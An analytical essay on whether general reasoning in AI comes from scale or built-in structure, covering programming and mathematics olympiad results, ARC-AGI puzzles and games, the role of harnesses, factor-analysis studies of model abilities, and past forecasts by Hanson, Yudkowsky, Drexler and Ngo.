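The contest was the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where school students attempt six problems, each split into subtasks that earn part of the marks. Entrants can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts. OpenAI describes its two systems in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It made the first, o1-ioi, by giving its reasoning model o1 extra reinforcement learning (RL) on programming problems.

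A language model can write thousands of programs in the time allowed, so the hard part is choosing which to submit. OpenAI's engineers designed a procedure for making that choice.

1. Split each problem into its subtasks and have the model write 10,000 programs for each one.
2. Have the model write code that generates random test inputs, and more code that checks whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. Keep the inputs that at least 75% of the checkers accept.
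3. Run every program on these inputs and group together the programs whose outputs all match.
4. Score each group by the average quality of its programs, using a learned estimate of quality and penalties for failing tests. Lower a group's score each time one of its programs goes in, so that other groups get a turn.
5. Submit the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtask and moving on when a subtask has full marks.

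With this procedure, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the same as the median contestant. Submitting 50 of its programs at random for each problem would have scored 156 on average. If the rules had allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi would have scored 362, just over the gold medal threshold of about 360, because it had often written a good program that the procedure failed to pick.

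OpenAI's later model o3 scored 395.64 on the same problems with the normal limit of 50 submissions. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, without dividing the problems into subtasks, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken o3 the most computation to write. During training, o3 also learned to check its own work. When it was unclear whether a fast program was correct, o3 often wrote a slow one that tried every possibility, then compared their answers on small inputs. These comparisons did part of what o1-ioi's test inputs did, though nobody had programmed o3 to make them.

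Ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, show how much each addition to o1 was worth.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Most of o1-ioi's improvement over o1 came from selecting among the programs it generated, and a crude filter contributed more than the rest of the selection procedure. But o3's lead over the complete o1-ioi system is nearly as large as that system's lead over o1.

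The comparison has several confounds. OpenAI gave o3 much more RL than o1, and the version of o3 that attempted the olympiad problems had also trained on newer data, though OpenAI checked that the problems weren't in it. OpenAI still used a hand-written rule to choose o3's 50 programs, though a very simple one, and it reports no score for o3 with the elaborate procedure or for o1-ioi with the simple rule. The result shows that a better-trained model could reach gold without the elaborate procedure, but the procedure might still have helped o3.

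A similar procedure worked very well with another model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has published, on the 2025 olympiad. Its method, GenCluster, also groups programs by behaviour, then holds a tournament. The language model compares one program from each group with ten random opponents and judges which of each pair is better. GenCluster then submits programs from the groups with the most wins.

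With 5,000 programs per subtask and the usual limit on submissions, GenCluster scored 446.75, enough for gold. Choosing randomly from the same programs scored 300.10. Choosing those with the longest reasoning scored 277.36, lower than random choice, although a similar rule had worked well enough for OpenAI's o3.

These results resemble the earlier comparison of convolutional networks and transformers, in which built-in structure helped most when training data were scarce. Hand-designed selection can make up for training a model hasn't had. OpenAI reported that its newer models would have placed sixth among the human contestants in 2025, higher than GenCluster, but it didn't disclose how it chose the models' submissions.

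### Mathematics olympiads

Mathematics went through a similar change between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 used a language model to suggest extra points and lines, and a hand-built logical engine to work out what followed from them. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

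A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported solving five problems for 35 points, enough for gold. Both used language models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contestants' time limit. The olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own.

This is good evidence that an advanced language model no longer needs a formal language or a separate logical engine to solve problems of this kind, but weaker evidence that mathematical skill emerged from unrelated training. Google had trained its version of Gemini on proofs and other multi-step reasoning, given it access to a curated collection of good solutions, and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions. It had moved the specialisation from the system's structure to the data and the prompt. The problems also differed between the two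 years, so an easier set could explain part of the improvement.

AlphaProof has an advantage even over general systems that score higher, because Lean rejects any invalid step in its proofs, whereas an expert has to read an ordinary proof to find out whether it is correct. This matters more as the problems get harder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) states that the company's general model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks. Readers who can't follow the proof have to rely on OpenAI or on the mathematicians who check it.

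General models can now do the formal work too. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards. According to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*, a team of 1,000 Fable agents checked the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by computer in 30 hours. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 5.5, had completed 26% of it in 18 hours. If the formal statement matches the theorem, the check doesn't depend on Anthropic's judgement. Humans found the proof in the 1990s, so this tests careful translation more than discovery.

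### Specialists in science, robotics and law

Predicting protein structures is the usual example of a task for specialised models, and general models now do it partly by using specialised ones. Gene therapies often use a capsid, the protein shell of a virus, for delivery. Journal du Net reports that Mythos 5.2 directed two open-source models to predict the structures of whole capsids, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that 28 of 34 predictions were accurate.

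Goldfeder and colleagues, who favour combinations of specialists, could cite this as support, since the general model relied on other models for the predictions. But Anthropic credits Mythos with finding a new way to do the job, and deciding how to use two tools on a problem is the kind of work a general reasoner should do. A fair test of Mythos's contribution would compare it with a biologist using the same two models.

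Until recently, robotics was a clearer case for specialised systems. On RoboDojo, a test in which an AI system controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically to control robots, and that it has improved at robotics tasks it was never explicitly trained on. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi quotes Alex Albert of Anthropic predicting that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too".

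"Most" implies that some specialised systems still do better, and factories need more reliability than 64.9%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is from a varied set of simulated tasks and the second is from a single real job. Still, the difference is typical, since a company with one job to automate can train for that job and has little reason to care whether the robot could also solve a puzzle cube.

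Many of today's specialised systems start as general ones. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra for Law, a version configured for lawyers, beat the ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra on a test of legal assignments. This agrees with Goldfeder and colleagues' expectation that a specialist will usually beat a generalist at the specialist's own job. But Astra for Law got most of its ability from the general model, so it is a poor example of an alternative to general training. The AlphaZero networks were specialists in a much stronger sense, because DeepMind trained each one from scratch on a single game.

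### Small systems built for ARC puzzles

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles offer a cleaner comparison, because people have built systems only to solve them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the private puzzles.

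CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and others, starts with no knowledge from other puzzles. It trains a new network on each puzzle alone and looks for the shortest description of that puzzle, which puts the preference for simple rules into practice. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the competitions, reports scores of about 20–34% on the original puzzles and 4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. So a system can infer some new rules from a few examples without pretraining. The low score on the harder set suggests that this approach rarely works when a puzzle combines several rules.

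The winning entry in the 2025 competition, NVARC, used a language model with 4 billion weights. Its developers generated artificial puzzles for training and let the model keep learning during the test. ARC Prize reports that it solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.20 each. The best systems that year proposed a solution, checked it and revised it repeatedly, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

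A system with no neural network can also compete at this level. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, which searches for short programs using hand-written pattern detectors. Case and Danger report that it scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, at less than a hundredth of a cent per puzzle. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. This supports Chollet's view that neural networks and program search have different strengths. The results are self-reported, and 31.53% is still far below human performance, since each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two ordinary members of the public.

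General models have since nearly solved the original puzzles, at a much higher cost. But they may, in effect, have become ARC specialists. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 received a puzzle as a grid of numbers. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. Gemini had evidently seen a lot of ARC data. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check, until few of the private puzzles are unfamiliar.

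### Games without instructions

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to be harder to prepare for. It is a set of 135 small games, of which 110 are private and deliberately unlike the public ones. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, and unlike the earlier tests in Brainfuck and Befunge, the games don't supply any rules or examples. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player can use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

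Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it. Their results also set the standard for efficiency. The score for each level is:

S = (h / a)²

h is the number of actions a good human player needed, and a is the number the AI system used. The ratio h / a is capped at 1.15. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI system used 20, the system scores 25% for that level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the fifth level has five times the weight of the first. A system that matched the human player on the first two levels of that game, took twice as many actions on the third and then got stuck would score 25% overall.

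When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and the other leading models scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. The severe scoring slightly understates the models' ability. The foundation stops a run once a system has used five times as many actions as a human, and a system that completed every level of every game just within that limit would score only about 4%, though that is still far above 0.50%.

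Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives a score of 99.9%, which Astra achieved with different software around the model.

With that software, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could complete the games.

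Judging by its notes, Astra did this by inventing a shorthand for each game, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state, and using it to record rules and plan moves. Nobody had given it a symbolic language for these games, and Chollet had doubted that neural networks could find exact structure of this kind. In another test, where it could run code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added programs for combat and moving guards. These are explicit world models, and Astra built them without a separate module for the purpose.

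How far this counts as emergence depends on Astra's training, which OpenAI hasn't described in enough detail to settle the question. Astra's result came six months after the test launched, which gave any developer time to train on similar games. ARC Prize tries to discount scores that come from preparation for its test, but it can't inspect a company's training data. The private games do at least guard against memorised solutions. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have definite goals, unlike most of what people do.

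### What the software around the model contributes

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the *harness*, the software that passes information to a model and manages its memory and tools. Astra's weights were the same in both tests. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote from one move to the next. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, also kept Astra's hidden reasoning and condensed it when it grew too long.

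The table shows the score for each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best run compared with $26,000. Without the adapter, Astra probably spent much of its effort rediscovering what it had already found. That might also explain why it did better with no effort than with low effort in the standard harness. A model with no hidden reasoning may do more of its thinking in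 its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

OpenAI had seen the same effect in July, when turning on the same two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With them on, Sol solved all six levels of one game, while no leading model had got past the first level in the official test. TNW criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Astra was tested with the adapter and Sol without it.

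Design outside the model clearly matters a lot, but the adapter only gives the model a better memory, not knowledge of the games or a strategy for playing them. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly, and the human players in ARC Prize's tests could remember theirs. The score with the adapter is therefore a reasonable measure of what Astra can do, while the standard score is better for comparing companies' models. Someone still had to design the memory, so it is built-in structure, of the same broad kind as AlphaZero's tree search.

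Other harnesses come closer to building in the answer. Before the launch, the foundation paid researchers to write harnesses while looking at only three of the games. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 from 0% to 97.1% but left its score on another game, BP35, at 0%. The model could evidently play TR87 once somebody had supplied a suitable strategy, much as GPS depended on its programmers, but that strategy didn't carry over to BP35.

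High scores with special harnesses therefore need careful interpretation. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its harness, compared with the official 30.16%. That score would mean little on the public games, because the foundation has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. If the harness did as well on private games, it would suggest that Opus 5 was also held back mainly by its memory and tools.

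The line between a model and its harness also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way for outside researchers to prompt GPT-3. OpenAI later used RL to train o1 to do it, which made the technique more reliable and more widely useful. The foundation thinks the most general ideas from harnesses usually end up inside the model this way, as hand-designed selection partly did with o3.

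### Whether one ability explains many scores

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people more than a century ago, and many explain it by a general factor of intelligence, called *g*. If language models had such a factor, it might be a sign that training produces one general reasoning ability.

*Factor analysis* looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could account for the correlations between tests. In the simplest case, all the tests correlate equally, with a correlation of r. For five tests, the share of the variation that lies along a single common dimension is then:

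share = (1 + 4r) / 5

If r is 0, the share is 20%, which is just one test's worth. If r is 0.8, it is 84%.

Several studies have found very large shares.

| Study | Tests | Share explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 12 | 65.6% |
| *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* | 8, in Danish | 75% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 | 75% |
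| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 5 | 90% |

The studies used slightly different methods, so their percentages aren't exactly comparable. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) has the largest clearly stated sample, with 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) has the highest percentage but used only 19 models. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found similar results for Scandinavian and English tests, so the pattern isn't limited to one language.

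The number of factors is less certain than the table suggests. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), a one-factor statistical model didn't fit the scores well, so the researchers added a second, weaker factor for knowledge, reading and writing. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. That may be due to chance, since some of the paper's correlations are based on as few as five models.

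Even one strong factor wouldn't show that models have a single reasoning ability, because developers improve many things at once. A company with more computing power usually trains a larger network on more text, more mathematics and more code. Suppose these resources account for 80% of the variation in every test score, and the remaining 20% is unrelated from one test to the next. Any two tests would then correlate at 0.8, and the main factor would explain 84% of the variation in five tests. This would happen even if each model used separate machinery for each subject.

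Model size seems to explain a lot. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which reviews the earlier studies, reports a correlation of 0.70 between the comprehension factor and the logarithm of the number of weights in a model. A better test would compare models that used the same amount of computing power and data to see whether a general factor remained.

In 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson found another way to get a general factor without a general ability. If there are 100 small, unrelated skills and each test draws on 60 of them at random, two tests will share 36 skills on average, so their scores will have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6. The main factor in five such tests would explain 68% of the variation, close to the lowest figure in the table. A language model with thousands of narrow skills could therefore produce these results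 if each test needs many of them.

The choice of tests matters too. Most benchmarks ask for short written answers about academic subjects or code, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes that many of them measure the same thing. Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. In March 2026, all the leading models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, so including it would have added almost no variation for the analysis to explain.

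Experiments that change a model's training are better evidence of whether different skills rely on the same mechanisms than correlations between finished models. When Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems, one improved at planning and the other got worse. If a single ability lay behind both mathematics and planning, improving it through mathematics should have helped both models to plan.

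## Forecasting what future AI systems will look like

Few detailed forecasts about the form of AI are old enough to check. Among those that are, predictions about broad trends, such as the growing use of computing power, have been more accurate than predictions about how the systems would work internally. Some forecasters expected AI to depend on hand-written knowledge, others on emulated brains or a large collection of specialised programs. Instead, a network design that Google researchers introduced for translation became the basis of most leading systems.

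### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

Between 2008 and 2013, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether a single AI system could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind. They also made smaller predictions that later events could test. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores these predictions by whose view would have left a believer more surprised by what happened. The table gives the main verdicts, with some qualifications from readers' comments.

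| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Clearly Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or emulated human brains? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, though both were very unsure |
| Will AI designs converge? | Doubtful | Yes | Clearly Hanson |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Disputed |
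| What matters more for progress? | Algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |
| Will AI need a few big insights or many small ones? | A few, perhaps ten | Many | Leans towards Hanson |

Hanson expected serious AI projects to import knowledge from Cyc, a hand-written store of common sense. Yudkowsky proposed testing a system by replacing every English name in it with a meaningless label and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well, but Cyc would be left with labels linked to other labels. Yudkowsky thought this showed that Cyc had never known anything about the real world. By 2011, Hanson accepted that Cyc might have too little information or store it in the wrong form.

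Yudkowsky's clearest mistake was about computing power. He estimated that a mind roughly as smart as a human's could probably run on an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, and maybe on one from 1996. But the computing power that researchers used to train AI doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, which is 16 doublings, or a factor of about 65,000. Yudkowsky has since suggested that researchers needed so much because they weren't clever enough to manage with less. That may be true, and nobody can prove that a 2008 desktop couldn't run such a mind, but someone who relied on his forecast would not have expected this growth.

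Hanson's best prediction was that AI designs would become more alike. In 2008 nearly every project had its own design, and Yudkowsky took this variety as a sign that projects would struggle to use each other's work. Hanson did not know which design would win, but he replied that new technologies usually begin in many styles and settle on one, as cars did after early experiments with steam. Most leading systems now use the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text.

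It is less clear whether AI systems can share learned knowledge. Developers often reuse part of a trained network for a new task, and they can sometimes combine two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights. But one reader of the review objected that there is no good way to exchange internal knowledge between two language models, and that developers mostly train new models from scratch.

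The question in Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson that is most relevant to where general reasoning comes from is also the hardest to score. In 2021, Yudkowsky said that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the picture he had argued for in the debate. He thought this error favoured his side, because GPT-3 was simpler and more general than he had expected, and Hanson had expected even less generality. Yudkowsky recalled arguing that people can design cars even though they have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". However, the reviewer searched the text of the debate and found neither this example nor any clear prediction that simple architectures would generalise well.

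Yudkowsky wrote that nobody would easily get human-level performance in biology research without a mind that could also learn many other jobs. This has held up so far. AlphaFold does one part of a biologist's work extremely well, and the systems that can attempt much of the rest are general models. But no system does the whole job yet, so the prediction is not settled.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that he couldn't recall making notable predictions about what AI would be able to do before it became general, and he credited Dario Amodei with something like an advance prediction of GPT-3's success. The reviewer thinks Hanson did slightly better overall, but one reader credited Yudkowsky on very general architectures and Hanson on computing power and large investments. That split seems fair, though the two men made too few clear predictions for it to show much about whom to trust next time.

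### Drexler's services model

Drexler (2019) made the most direct forecast that general ability would come from many specialised systems, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In his model, called *comprehensive AI services*, each service does some kind of task, such as translating documents or designing machine parts, and some services develop new ones. If a farmer needed a program to diagnose crop diseases, a development service could gather images, train a specialised system and test it. Together, the services could learn to do almost any task, although no single service could.

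Drexler argued that the best way to build broad abilities is to combine well-focused ones, and that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value". He also expected AI to speed up AI research through many tools working together, without any one agent rewriting itself.

Developers have mostly built broad abilities in the opposite way, by training one large model on a wide range of material and then adapting it. The same model can then write a contract, debug a program and explain a medical test. People now routinely use general chatbots even for translation, which was Drexler's example of a specialised service that could become superintelligent. Drexler recognised that a translation system might benefit from broad knowledge of the world, but he thought it could have that knowledge and still keep to its narrow task. But developers found that a model with enough knowledge to translate well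 could do many other things too.

His predictions about how people would use AI were more accurate. Companies sell access to their models as a service, and the models mostly do limited tasks that a person has chosen. General models also call on specialist programs, as Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 did when it directed two protein-structure models. And AI companies use their own models to help develop the next ones, though a general model does much of this work.

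The evidence is therefore fairly clear on Drexler's forecast of how developers would produce general ability, but unclear on the rest of his forecast. The market for agents that do many kinds of work suggests that generality has a lot of commercial value. But the agents Drexler had in mind were unified minds with broad goals of their own, and most of today's agents take their goals from users. His model was also partly a recommendation, because he thought bounded services would be safer, and a recommendation that developers ignored is not a failed prediction.

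### Ngo's predictions about particular jobs

In 2020, Ngo doubted that training systems separately for each task would take AI as far as Drexler thought. But he expected this approach to do well where developers could collect a lot of data.

His most confident prediction was that the task-based approach would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before systems that generalise from other experience could drive that well. This looks mostly right. Waymo's cars, which were developed specifically for driving, carry passengers without a human driver in several American cities. By Waymo's own analysis, they have fewer injury-causing crashes per mile than human drivers. But they operate only in areas that Waymo has prepared for, so calling them superhuman at driving in general would still be an overstatement. Waymo has also experimented with a driving model built on Google's Gemini, which makes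 the two approaches harder to distinguish than they were in 2020.

Ngo wrote more tentatively that the task-based approach *might* automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics, given the right data. In mathematics, general language models won olympiad gold a year after DeepMind's specialised systems narrowly missed it. In law, OpenAI's specialist product is a version of its general model. Medicine uses both specialised programs, which read scans in hospitals, and general models, which answer patients' questions and summarise records.

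These results don't contradict Ngo, who said only that the task-based approach might succeed, but they suggest that he underestimated how soon the other approach would compete in these fields. The two approaches have also partly merged, since developers now give broadly trained models a lot of practice at mathematics.

His prediction about chief executives, that AI would master such jobs by generalising from other tasks, is still untested.

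In 2021, Ngo added that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many other office jobs while it was still far from general intelligence. Progress in mathematics and programming fits this well. It's harder to say whether these systems are far from general intelligence, because that depends on the definition. Ngo also said that his belief in a continuous path from memorising to general intelligence deserved less credit because he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view before the GPT models appeared.

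### Why the transformer was hard to foresee

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 to translate text, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site. Many earlier translation systems read a sentence one word at a time, so they had to keep the beginning of a long sentence in memory until they reached the end. A transformer can compare every word directly with every other word. During training, it can also process all the words at once, which suits graphics chips that do many calculations in parallel.

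"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and described plans to extend it to images, audio and video, but its evidence came almost entirely from language. In 2018, OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT showed that developers could pretrain one transformer on ordinary text and adapt it to many language tasks. In 2020, GPT-3 did new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" showed that a transformer applied to image patches could rival convolutional networks. A well-informed forecaster might have recognised the transformer's importance for language a year after its invention, but its importance for other fields only after about three years.

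To forecast this earlier, someone would have had to correctly predict the design, the chips that made it practical, the huge collections of text, and that performance would keep improving as all three grew. Small tests couldn't have settled the last point, because the most surprising abilities appeared only in large models.

The transformer also has an obvious weakness that could have misled forecasters. The number of comparisons a basic transformer makes grows with the square of the text's length, so 1,000 words need about a million comparisons and 10,000 words need about 100 million. Researchers proposed dozens of designs that need less computation. By mid-2023 none had replaced the standard kind in more than a few niches, though a forecaster could reasonably have expected one to take over. The transformer's successor is hard to predict for the same reason. It may already exist in a paper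 that few people have read, and nobody will know until a developer pays to train a very large version.

### What researchers told the AAAI survey

The most widely reported survey on whether present methods will lead to general AI comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. For a report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, asking whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents called this unlikely or very unlikely.

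RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% of respondents considered neural networks alone insufficient. More than 60% also thought that a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, using explicit symbols and rules. On their face, these are strong majorities in favor of building in more structure.

The sample limits what the survey results show. About 67% of respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies, and around a fifth were students, so few are likely to have trained the largest models. Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and 36% answered those in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report. If a third of the sample answered the question on AGI, the 76% would be about 120 people, who may have chosen the topic because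 they had strong views.

The wording matters even more. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presents the question as one about large language models, but it asked about scaling up all current approaches. Someone who thinks a language model needs only a better memory and a way to keep learning could answer "unlikely", and so could someone who thinks neural networks are a mistake. It is also hard to know what "half symbolic" means for a language model that writes and runs a computer program.

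The answers are also fairly old for this field. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new and ARC-AGI-3 didn't exist. The survey is good evidence that many academic researchers were sceptical then, but weak evidence about whether they were right, since the same community had generally not expected language models to get as far as they had.

### The arguments for a new approach

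Three of the field's best-known researchers think that something important is missing, though they disagree about what it is.

Yann LeCun, who helped invent convolutional networks and left Meta to found a company that builds world models, thinks predicting text is the wrong foundation. A young child takes in far more information through the eyes than a model can get from text, and much of what people know about the physical world is too obvious for anyone to write down. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, he wants systems to plan with a learned world model instead.

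LeCun has also argued that errors build up when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a 1% chance of sending the answer irretrievably wrong, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer almost never. The calculation is correct, but its assumption now looks doubtful. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens and correct mistakes along the way, so most errors aren't irretrievable. His point about the physical world is stronger, though people born blind also learn to reason generally, so vision can't be essential.

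Richard Sutton objects to learning by imitation. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what happens when it does something. A model in use doesn't get a result that shows whether its answer was good, and its weights don't change if the answer was bad. He therefore wants agents that have goals and learn continually from their own experience. He suspects that such agents will overtake large language models, as earlier learning systems overtook hand-written ones, although many people cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* in support of making language models larger.

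The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI makes the related argument that an agent that only watches or reads can't learn how to act. Of those who answered the chapter's questions, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. But Fable 5.2's results in simulated robotics suggest that a model trained largely on recorded data can learn at least some physical tasks. Developers now reward models for results as well as imitation, which addresses part of Sutton's criticism, but not the part about learning after release.

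Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, says that models generalise much worse than people. He told Patel in 2025 that a model can do extremely well on difficult tests but introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared today's models to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming by practising for 10,000 hours. He thinks another student, who does nearly as well after 100 hours, will probably have the better career. Sutskever expects present methods to keep improving but to stop short, and he thinks finding out why people generalise so well is a research problem that more computing power won't solve by itself.

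Amodei answers this kind of argument by saying that a model doesn't have to learn as people do. Pretraining gives it far more knowledge than any person has, RL adds skill, and it can learn within a single task from the documents and instructions it receives. He thinks these may be enough to produce most of the economic effects people expect from general AI, even if nobody finds a way for models to keep learning on the job. A company could also afford to give a model the 10,000 hours of practice, because every copy would then have the skill.

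The disagreement is partly about whether every job allows that much practice. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in about as few actions as people or fewer, which counts against the claim that models can't learn efficiently from experience. But those games are short, and Astra could keep everything it had learned in its notes and working memory. Sutton and Sutskever's concerns would be harder to dismiss if models still failed at jobs that take a person months to learn.

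### A bet on the transformer

The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have bet on the narrower question of whether a "Transformer-like model" will still have the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one will. People can trade on the result with play money in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* market.

The price was 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 2024, the users will_aldred and elifland posted a nearly identical question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art*, on Metaculus, another forecasting site. The estimate was 72% in October 2024, 90% in February 2025 and 98% in October 2025, though only 13 to 19 people had made forecasts.

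The gap between 98% and the prices on Manifold is too large to come from different information about the technology, since the facts are public. Play money gives traders little reason to correct a price, and some may worry about how the judges will treat hybrids. One commenter asked about Jamba, a model that combines transformer layers with layers of another kind. If such a model took the lead, the bet could depend on how the judges interpret "Transformer-like". Companies also don't always publish the architecture of their best models, so the judges may have to rely on what outsiders can infer.

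Frankle looks likely to win, because most of the leading models whose designs are known are still transformers. One trader stopped betting against him after concluding that researchers would spend the next few years improving reinforcement learning and mostly stop looking for new architectures. If that trader is right, a win for Frankle would show that the transformer is hard to replace, but not that it is enough for general reasoning. Developers could keep the transformer and still change the training objective, add a new kind of memory or find a way for models to learn after release. LeCun and Sutton could therefore be right about what is missing even if Frankle wins.

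### Forecasting without naming an architecture

Some forecasters avoid the question of architecture by estimating how much computing power training a general AI would take, and when developers will have it. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She used the human brain and evolution as *compute anchors*, which are amounts of computation, known or estimated, that might be comparable to what an AI needs.

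1. Estimate how much the brain computes. A common but very uncertain figure is 10^15 operations per second.
2. Multiply by the time it takes to learn. A person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 32, which gives 10^24 operations.
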